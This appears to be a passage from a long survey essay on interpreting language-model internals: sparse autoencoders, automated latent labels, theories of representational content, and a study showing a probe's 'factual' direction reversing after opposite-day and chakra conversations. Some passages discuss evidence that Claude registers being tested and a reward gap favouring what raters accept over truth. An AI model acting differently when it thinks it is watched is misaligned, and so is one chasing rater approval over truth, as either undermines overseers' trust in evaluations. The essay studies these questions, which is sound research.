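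In a real language model nobody knows the correct list, so they compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. One kind kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. Another could move them, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. A third kept its encoder fixed, so that chance largely settled which inputs would activate each latent. On Gemma 2 2B, they report these scores:

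| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If an SAE with largely random directions does this well, a good score can't show that an ordinary SAE has found the network's own units. Ordinary SAEs may still have learned something, though. The second kind of handicap is milder than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a sizeable learned component. Also, the features in the artificial data are independent, unlike real ones.

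Checking whether latents reappear is a more demanding test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that an SAE can function well without reproducible latents.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, think the trouble is that nobody had said what the tests were for. In their view, a list of latents should provide the basic units of an explanation, and ideally each latent would correspond to one concept and each concept to one latent. They derive five criteria from this:

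- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- The list leaves out no concept.
- No latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- Every latent is active for some inputs.
- Only a few latents are active for any one input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

They also object to weighting all latents equally when averaging. In the SAEs they examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation, and in some SAEs over 30 per cent. The latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An SAE with thousands of clear latents can therefore have a good average even when the few that dominate its explanations are hard to interpret.

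The five criteria don't require a list of units to be unique. Zhang and Wang check a list against a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and they count a unit as atomic if the chosen explanation doesn't divide it further. Both the six latents and the nine could pass, depending on whether one wants to explain colours and shapes or whole objects. This is a sensible standard for explanations, but it doesn't determine which units the network has.

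### A poor tool, or no list to find?

All this could be due to flaws in the SAEs. In the artificial tests, a correct list existed and most of the SAEs missed it, and TopK's success in the easier version shows that the data contained enough information to find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the latents of two SAEs correspond one to one. The proof first matches groups of latents. If two groups in one SAE share exactly one latent, and the matching groups in the other SAE also share exactly one, those two latents must be counterparts. If real networks met the conditions, disagreement between seeds would be a fault that better training could fix.

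But some features may not come in separate units. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does. An SAE can represent such a curve with a few latents that together span the space it lies in, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. In practice, SAEs tend to produce a confusing mixture of the two. Because the curve has no natural divisions, two SAEs that divide it in different places can be equally accurate, and neither has the single correct list of units.

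Grindrod resists the idea that this is true of features in general. There is a third direction between any two, which seems to imply infinitely many features, but we don't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". Grindrod's point seems right for salt, and it is compatible with what Bhalla and colleagues say about temperature.

A better tool might look for whole shapes. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests a method meant to give each shape its own block of several latents. It ran ten copies of the method, with different seeds, on artificial data to see whether they recovered 128 known shapes. Straight segments, spheres, helices and doughnut-like rings nearly always had their own block. Other shapes had one in only some runs, but every shape had one in at least one run. So allowing units larger than single directions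 removes part of the disagreement. But a block for colour would still contain a continuous range of colours, so it would not make "blue" a definite type.

Each explanation therefore seems to be right about some latents, and nobody knows the proportions. The best evidence for separable units is that about half the latents in GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run. This agreement rules out accidents of the starting weights, but not a bias that all the SAEs share. If sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it does so for every seed, so all the SAEs could learn the same nine latents while the network used six.

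Definite type doesn't strictly require a unique list. Peg solitaire and its domino version are formally equivalent despite having different numbers of types, and two lists of latents could both be correct in the same way. The SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents aren't equivalent, because the larger one has latents for information that the smaller one lost. Even if two lists were equivalent, one would still have to show that the network's later layers treat the activations as the lists specify, by changing one unit at a time and observing the effect on the network.

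## What gives an internal unit its meaning

A sparse autoencoder produces unnamed latents. For each one, a researcher has a direction and a record of the texts that activate it, and must work out what it stands for, if anything. Haugeland's condition of systematic interpretation sets a high standard for this work because the labels must together make sense of the whole system.

### How latents get their labels

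An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers have automated the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations on 10 million tokens and, for each latent, selected 40 short passages that activated it. They gave these passages to a language model, with the activating tokens marked, and had it describe what the passages had in common. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A million descriptions cost about $200.

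Another language model then tests each description on further passages. Three tests are common:

- Simulation. The model predicts how active the latent is at each text token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.
- Detection. The model picks out the passages that activate the latent.
- Fuzzing. Each passage has a few marked text tokens, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

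Paulo and colleagues found that describing a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly often gives a narrow description that misses its weaker responses, while sampling evenly from the whole range of activations can give one too broad to mean much. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices like which passages to use dominate the variation in scores.

A high score can also be an accident of how the test was put together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small. The passages that activated a latent were 17 text tokens long, and in 91 per cent of them the strongest activation fell on the ninth. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth text token is marked scored 0.979. Guessing would score 0.5, and the language models that had read the descriptions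 averaged 0.838. (The tests did not record the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.)

This doesn't mean that the language models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. Chen also ran simulation tests on passages cut at random places, which removes the clue. One model's predictions then correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when it had descriptions of other latents. So the labels carry information, though probably less than the usual scores suggest.

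A good score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything, since SAEs can score well on networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this result in many settings for transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Presumably even a random layer preserves some information about the input words, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

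Researchers can test a latent without a label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows a language model five passages, one of which does not activate the latent, and asks it to find the intruder. Success is evidence that the latent responds to something recognizable, which is relevant to whether the latent has a definite type, but it doesn't establish what the latent responds to.

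### A glossary or an interpretation

Code B in Haugeland's arithmetic puzzle had to make sense of all the machine's outputs together. Labels for latents rarely have to pass such a joint test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, normally draws 1,000 latents at random and scores each description separately.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and three latents are active on the way to its answer, "Austin". One researcher labels them "Texas", "state capitals" and "Austin". Another labels them "ranching", "government buildings" and "live music". The second set might score fairly well, because texts about Texas often mention ranches, and texts about Austin often mention live music. But a step from ranching and government buildings to live music makes no sense, and we notice this only when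 we read the labels together.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a real experiment with this question. Researchers found a unit for Texas that became active before Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer. When they suppressed it and activated a unit for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The label "ranching" would give no reason to expect that answer. The experiment comes close to Haugeland's standard because it tests whether the model's next step makes sense under several labels at once.

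It has two limits. The units belonged to a substitute model that researchers trained to imitate Claude, although they observed the effects in Claude itself. It also took a lot of human work for just one of the billions of prompts a language model answers.

Most labels describe only what activates a latent, not what the latent then does. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore devised a further test, in which they strengthen a latent while the model writes and measure how much easier it becomes for another model to guess the description from the text:

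score = average of log *p*(description | altered text) − average of log *p*(description | ordinary text)

If the intervention makes the description ten times as probable, the score is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. Stronger interventions are easier to recognize, so scores for different latents are comparable only at the same strength.

Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring descriptions takes little compute, which makes it easy to filter out bad ones. Filtering is sensible for making a useful glossary, but it leaves some units without a description, and an interpretation in Haugeland's sense has to cover every token. Somebody who could read nine of the fifteen marks in the puzzle would not have deciphered the machine. An interpretation also needs a rule for combining meanings, which the labels lack.

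By Haugeland's standard, then, most labelled SAEs provide part of a glossary. The equation that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS includes such a rule, so it may be the closest thing to a systematic interpretation of a language model, but it covers only six tasks.

### Sentences, pictures and vectors

Even a complete set of labels would consist of words, and Haugeland later gave a reason to doubt that words can always express what a vector represents. As Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, Haugeland argued in a 1991 essay that the basic kinds of representation, which he calls genera, differ in what they represent. On the usual view, a sentence about a dog and a picture of the dog can have the same content and differ only in how they represent it.

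Logical representations, such as sentences, pick out particular objects and properties. Iconic representations, such as photographs, represent how values vary in relation to one another, for instance how light and dark vary across a scene. The sentence "The Earth is round" identifies an object and attributes a property to it, and would still be true if the Earth were transparent. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background shows that one region is darker than its surroundings, but it identifies no object or property. Haugeland uses "content" here to mean the thing represented, as the representation presents it, whether or not it is really like that.

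Haugeland holds that a photograph of a page describing the dog only records the description. The photograph represents a pattern of ink, from which someone who can read may recover the words. It doesn't have the description's content, so photographing the page doesn't turn one kind of representation into the other.

Real translation takes what Haugeland calls "wits". A photograph of a crime scene doesn't contain the fact that the object on the floor is a knife, so a mechanical procedure cannot extract that fact from it. A person who knows what knives look like can supply it.

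One of Roth's readers objected that if "content" just means the object, a photograph and a sentence can share it. Another proposed a continuum from a full-scale model through photographs, drawings and the London Underground map to graphs and finally sentences, with less resemblance at each step. This amendment seems reasonable, and it removes the sharp line between genera. But translation is still difficult, because a sentence leaves out most of what a photograph shows and adds things that the photograph doesn't show.

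Haugeland's essay leads up to the question of whether distributed representation is a genus of its own. Most definitions of "distributed" concern how the represented items correspond to the units, but *Distributed vs. local representation* cites Haugeland for the view that this correspondence is not its essence. The rest of his argument implies that being spread over many units could not be enough to make distributed representation a third genus, because that is a fact about the vehicle, and a third genus would need its own kind of content.

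Evidence from language models suggests that one distributed code can carry several kinds of content. GPT-OSS's vectors for simple sentences can be divided into words and roles, which is the structure of a logical representation. Llama 3.1's vectors for temperatures lie along a smooth curve, which is more like the scale on a thermometer. Both sets of vectors are spread over many units. So distributed representations may not form a genus, and a researcher would have to find out case by case what kind of content a vector has.

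Haugeland's distinction between recording and representing also applies here. In experiments by McCoy and colleagues, a separate network reconstructs a sentence from the vector for its full stop. This shows only that the vector records much of the sentence.

### Labels that add content

If translating a vector into words takes intelligence, the label may contain more than the vector does. A language model that reads forty passages and writes "mentions of dogs" draws on its background knowledge of dogs. It adds an object and a category, as a detective does with the photograph of the knife. The latent may respond to something that has no name, such as the kinds of sentence in which "dog" is a likely next word, and the label would not show this.

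Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) show the problem most clearly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the vector from this text alone. Training rewards the pair for minimizing the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The trained NLAs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the vectors.

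This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by starting from summaries that another model wrote and penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from that style. They also report that the explanations can be wrong in their details. For example, an NLA's explanation for a text about a historical dynasty might describe the text as mentioning a particular king when it doesn't. One explanation for this error is that the vector contains something like the dynasty, and the verbalizer, which is a complete and capable language model, adds the king.

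Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a vector without describing it correctly. A postman told to deliver a parcel to the house beside the church may find the right house even if the "church" is a library. Similarly, an explanation containing a false claim may still let the reconstructor find the right vector. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* also calls its starting descriptions "plausible" rather than "true", because nobody has an independent record of what the network computes.

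Editing an explanation and checking whether the model's output changes gives better evidence than reconstruction. In one test, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the explanation captured something that affects the output.

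It is harder to say what a vector represents when its label describes a state of mind. NLA explanations sometimes suggest that Claude believes it is being tested. They do so more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can identify unspoken awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a vector that only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. This seems right, because "this prompt looks artificial" and "I am being tested" differ in content, and the evidence so far fits both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes rather than individual claims. That helps with the invented king but not with this problem, since a mistaken theme could recur every time.

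### Numbers that fit two stories

The word "belief" may be the wrong label, which raises the question of what would make another label right. The distinction between vehicle and content helps here. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan, 2018) illustrates it with an adding machine, which needs a realization function that maps physical states to numerals and an interpretation function that maps those numerals to numbers. The machine adds if, whenever it is in the states for *n* and *m*, it goes into the state for *n* + *m*. Most of the work on SAEs concerns the first mapping, and labels are an attempt at the second.

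In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) study the form of an interpretation function for transformers and similar systems without asking what justifies it. In their scheme, a vector refers to an object, each position in the vector stands for a property, and the number in that position is the object's value for the property. They interpret the weights as specifying how a transformation preserves, replaces or combines the properties, not as referring to objects.

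For example, let a vector describe a rectangle by its width, 2, and its height, 3. A transformation with weights 2 and 2 produces 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 10. If the inputs are width and height, the output is the perimeter. Giunti and Garavaglia call a transformation a "transforming concept" when its effect on the numbers corresponds in this way to its effect on the properties they represent. An interpretation of a network would then have to fit together from one layer to the next, and scoring labels separately does not test this.

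The numbers could equally well describe a café where coffee costs 2 and cake costs 3, with the output being the bill for two of each. Both interpretations are coherent, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Giunti and Garavaglia accept this kind of ambiguity. They address which meanings a system's parts receive and how these meanings fit together, but not whether the parts really represent anything or what makes it so.

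That is a reasonable order of work, since an interpretation is needed before a theory can explain what grounds it. A more practical difficulty is that the scheme assigns a property to every position in a vector, but each position is a single unit, and many units respond to parts of several features. The properties that fit the positions may therefore be impossible to name.

### Causes and training history

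An obvious way to decide whether the numbers represent the rectangle or the café is to find out which of them the numbers come from. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this one of four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The conditions are that the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

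Information has an exact definition here:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*H*(*X*) measures how surprising the value of *X* is on average, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) measures how surprising it still is once we know *Y*. If half of all texts are about dogs, and a latent is active in exactly those texts, then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a text is about dogs removes all the surprise, so the latent carries 1 bit of information about the topic. But the latent will also carry some information about vets, leads and cats. The other conditions are meant to exclude this extra information. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but the map doesn't represent the ink, because nothing people do when they find their way with the map is related to ink.

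In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state's meaning also depends on its history. On their account, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They argue that language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people write about the world they live in. A model trained on text therefore has an indirect causal link to dogs and uranium, just as people who read about ancient cities have an indirect link to those cities. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers, and this training keeps some states because the information they carry helps the model answer truthfully.

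More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that has learned to predict legal moves in a board game can have states that track the board, because tracking it helps the model predict the next move. On their view, reference depends on whether training selected the states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. They also conclude that a camera or a robotic body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

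Egan discusses the main objection to such theories. Suppose that a state in a frog's brain causes it to flick out its tongue. Supporters of theories based on natural function have variously proposed that the state means "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing". Evolution would have favoured the state under any of these meanings, because the same things in the frog's surroundings fit all three descriptions.

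Training leaves the same kind of gap. If people rate a chatbot's answers, a state that tracks truth and a state that tracks what the raters will accept earn the same reward when the raters are right, but only the second earns it when they are wrong. The history of selection may therefore support the label "what the raters will accept" rather than "true".

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, raises another problem. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as thermostats, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, so the theory may imply that those states refer to the world too. A supporter could accept that they do, in a minimal way, since Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that content requires a mind or understanding. But then the theory wouldn't explain how a language model's content differs from a thermostat's.

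### Content as a gloss

Egan concludes that causes and history limit what a state can represent but don't settle it. On her view, the vehicles are real parts of the system, and the content is a gloss that a theorist adds to explain some ability. Two theorists can therefore describe the same state in a frog differently without either being mistaken. One who wants to explain how the frog gets enough to eat will say that the state represents flies, and one who wants to explain how its visual system works may say that it represents small dark moving things.

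This doesn't make content arbitrary. Nobody could justifiably interpret a frog's brain states as representing share prices, since those states don't rise and fall with the market. Within such limits, though, the choice of interpretation depends on what is useful. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of the prior question of how to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the correct one, and interpretability researchers could likewise use different decompositions for different purposes.

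Egan's view fits current practice well. Like Haugeland, Egan holds that an interpretation comes from somebody who makes sense of the system, although Haugeland's test concerns the whole system and Egan's concerns whether it can be explained. But Egan's view gives content no role in explaining what happens inside the network, and many philosophers want the content of a state to help explain what the state causes. Egan says that the mathematical account of a mechanism, together with facts about what its states normally vary with, is enough to explain its success. If a model misleads a user, an auditor would like to say that it did so because it represented the user as gullible. On Egan's view, that explanation is a convenient summary of a causal account that doesn't mention gullibility.

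A gloss also threatens a regress, since it needs a theorist whose own thoughts already mean something. This is a serious problem for a theory of the human mind, but it matters less for networks because Haugeland's symbols need only derivative meaning.

### Convention, and symbols that designate nothing

Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, give people a central role in making something a symbol. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, they distinguish symbols from icons, which resemble what they stand for, and from indices, which are physically connected to it, as smoke is to fire. A symbol is linked to what it stands for only by convention, and it must mean something to an interpreter to be a symbol at all. On this account, a latent that is active whenever the text mentions dogs is at most an index.

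Santoro and colleagues therefore look for symbols in behaviour rather than in mechanisms. They describe people's use of symbols as receptive (people learn existing conventions), constructive (they invent new ones), embedded (each symbol's meaning depends on the others), malleable (people change meanings on purpose), meaningful (people understand why their reasoning works) and graded (all of this comes in degrees). Their assessment of AI from 2021 is out of date, but their account of symbols doesn't depend on it.

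They also deny that a symbol has to be discrete. People vary the pitch and volume of a word endlessly, and listeners still treat it as the same word. Haugeland could agree, because for him a token's type depends on how the rules treat it. They do disagree with him about malleability, which makes changes of meaning part of using symbols well, whereas constancy limits those changes.

If a symbol needs an interpreter, it is unclear what would fill that role inside a network. If later layers count, every unit that affects a later layer has an interpreter, and the requirement excludes almost nothing. If they don't count, a unit becomes a symbol only when researchers agree on a label for it, and then it is a symbol for them and not for the network. Santoro and colleagues allow an interpreter to settle a convention "simply internally", but they don't explain how one part of a network could agree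 on anything with another.

By contrast, Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, removes meaning from the definition of a symbol. He defines a symbol as an atom, which contains no smaller symbols and is distinct from other symbols. It may also combine with others, designate something or carry a number, but it doesn't have to. Under this definition, every unit in a network is a hybrid symbol, which is a symbol with a number attached, in this case the unit's activation.

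Rosenbloom applies this to a small network that receives a word as six activations and produces another word. The six input activations together designate the word, and through it a person or thing. Each unit in the middle designates only the procedure of adding up its inputs and transforming the sum, not an object. Rosenbloom thinks this fits the intuition that "there are no fixed meanings inside the network".

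This conclusion comes from looking at the middle units only one at a time. By Rosenbloom's own account, single input units don't designate anything either, but the pattern across all six does. A pattern across the middle units might also designate something, and the experiments on larger networks suggest that some do. The definition is also so broad that every network counts as a symbol system, so the claim is hard to refute but doesn't answer Haugeland's question.

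### New words for machine concepts

On all these accounts, a unit's content might not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because networks learn under pressures very different from those that shaped people. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that interpretability needs new words.

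Hewitt and colleagues discuss a unit that OpenAI found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked how positive a text was. They think it should have a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript *m* for "machine", because the familiar word encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they call sentiment. A new word would remind them to check how the unit's response differs from their own concept. A good new word would be neither too specific to reuse nor too general to be informative, and people could combine it with the words they already have.

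The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable. They accept that a long description of a machine concept in ordinary language may always be possible, and an opponent might say that is enough, but they compare it to having to describe a house every time you want to mention one.

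Researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only that word's vector, using pairs of better and worse responses. The rest of the model stayed the same, so its behaviour changes only when somebody uses the word. One such word meant roughly "give varied answers". In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9, the model without the word nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having found the number. Using the word greatly improved its chances.

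That word taught a human concept to a machine. To teach a machine concept to humans, they had Gemma score its own responses and trained a new word, "good*ₘ*", on the best and worst of them. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good*ₘ*", the model produced an effusive one. When asked for one that was "extremely not good*ₘ*", it refused to give a recipe. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so this response reflected something about its standards. The new word can also combine with "extremely" and "not", although training included no negated examples. The average scores differed less than these two responses might suggest, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

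A new word avoids adding the wrong content only because it adds hardly any content. Roth and a reader discuss a similar trick for translating pictures into sentences, which is to name a picture's content and then use the name. They agree that this is cheating, because the name refers to the content without representing it. The word "good*ₘ*" has the same weakness until somebody studies how the model responds to it and learns what it covers. The word also stands for a pattern in Gemma's behaviour as a whole, so even someone who had mastered it would not know which units inside the model, if any, have that meaning.

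## Whether a unit keeps its meaning from one context to another

A label for a unit is of little use if the unit means one thing in a recipe and another in a poem. Researchers usually work out a label from one set of texts and apply it to others. This is safe only if the unit meets the condition of constancy, which is that a type has the same meaning wherever its tokens occur. Connectionists and their critics were already arguing about this in the 1980s, using a cup of coffee as an example.

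### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

At a meeting in 1984, Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky (1988) tried this on an imaginary network in which each unit stands for a simple feature.

| Unit | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
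| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference represents coffee, but only coffee as it is in a cup. Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) gives other examples. A can of coffee minus the can leaves burnt-smelling granules in the shape of a cylinder. A tree with coffee minus the tree leaves brown beans hanging in mid-air, and a man with coffee minus the man leaves a whole cup of coffee.

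Smolensky concluded that a network's representations have parts, but that these differ from written symbols in two ways. The division into parts is only approximate, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. The parts also depend on context. A symbol in a written formula looks the same whatever symbols surround it, but in the network, context changes the activations that make up the symbol. The vectors for coffee in different contexts therefore have only a family resemblance. Smolensky thought this was enough for most purposes, because what the vectors have in common leads the network to process them similarly.

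In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin deny that this gives Smolensky a way out of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma about systematicity. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition: one expression is a "Classical constituent" of another only if the first is tokened whenever the second is. The coffee vector taken from the can represents granules, which a cup of coffee doesn't contain, so it is not a Classical constituent of the cup-of-coffee representation. The vector taken from the cup passes the test, but it doesn't occur in the can-of-coffee representation. So no single coffee vector can explain why anyone who can think about coffee in a cup can also think about coffee in a can.

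Lormand's more interesting reply is that the example mislabels the difference vector, whose meaning does not depend on context. If one unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt smell", the two together should mean "hot liquid with a burnt smell". The whole difference vector then means "hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, touching porcelain" wherever it occurs. Lormand also offers a test, which is that a symbol for a cup with coffee should respond to a cup of dried coffee or of coffee beans, and Smolensky's pattern would not.

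A network would not represent coffee just by having the whole family of vectors, either. It would also have to represent the liquid in the cup and the beans on the tree as the same stuff. Lormand thinks it would need a further symbol for this, and sees no reason why that would not be a context-independent symbol for coffee.

This argument is convincing about the coffee example, but relabelling is easy there because Smolensky stipulated what every unit means. Lormand accepts that the strategy depends on the coffee symbols being composed of symbols for features. Nobody has listed the features of a trained network, so a new label needs as much evidence as the old one did. Language models also give better evidence of stable meanings than Smolensky's example suggests, at least within a sentence. The same vector represents "linguist" whether the word is a subject or an object, though a long conversation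 would be a harder test.

### A direction for "factual"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction for "factual" keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B.

They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which gave them equal numbers of both. They also checked the questions by hand. General questions included "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

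Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. This shows how Gemma represents both the right and the wrong answer, whichever it would have given itself. They trained a probe on 90 per cent of the general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the other 10 per cent for testing. They summarized the results as a margin:

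margin = sum over all questions of [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive if the factual answers score higher overall, and negative if they score lower. Here is an example with two questions and invented numbers:

| | Score of factual answer | Score of other answer | Difference |
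|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The margin is 5 + 3 = 8 before the conversation and −4 − 2 = −6 after it. If every score fell by 2, the margin would stay the same, so a general drift towards "non-factual" does not affect it. But one question can outweigh the others, since differences of −8 and 2 also add up to −6 although only the first has reversed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores of factual and non-factual answers separately, and the reversals they report appear there too.

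### Opposite day

They began with a short prompt of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the next two, Gemma appears to claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this prompt, the probe scored wrong answers to new science questions as more factual than right ones. The scores from a similar probe for ethics also reversed. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent.

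An obvious explanation is that the probe had never measured truth. In ordinary conversation the true answer is also the answer Gemma is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on ordinary questions could have learned to detect either one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, with answers still labelled by what is really true. To do well, this probe had to separate right answers from wrong ones whether or not Gemma was supposed to invert them. They used it for the conversations that followed.

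### Chakras, arguments and stories

In one of these conversations, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed them as though it had, and then asked their questions. Gemma's accuracy changed as follows:

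| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The activations changed in the same way. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative, even with the sturdier probe. This reversal doesn't depend on whether the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is "no", as Lampinen and colleagues take it to be, because the same answer was on one side of the line before the conversation and on the other side after it. The chakras conversation gives the same result with less disputable questions.

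Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for the probe partly by how well it handled general questions after these same conversations, so the stability of those questions is a little less impressive than it looks. But this also makes the reversal more striking, because they had picked a layer where the direction was as stable as possible. The contrast also appeared in the other layers where they could read factuality reliably, from about a third of the way through the model.

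They tried several variations:

- Gemma's own words. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script, the result was similar.
- An argument. In a scripted debate between two language models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.
- A correction. They added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review and the model criticizes its earlier answers. The scores moved a good part of the way back, but the margin stayed negative.
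- Other models. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version changed little. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the researchers to test it on the conversations.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the scores for questions about that topic hardly changed. Scores changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also called Gemma. It seems to matter that Gemma appears to have made the strange claims in its own voice, since mentioning such claims is not enough to reverse the scores.

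These activations come from after the answer, so they can't show whether the direction affects which answer Gemma gives. Lampinen and colleagues therefore found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicts whether the right answer is "yes", and pushed the activations along it. This made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions with no conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, however, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation.

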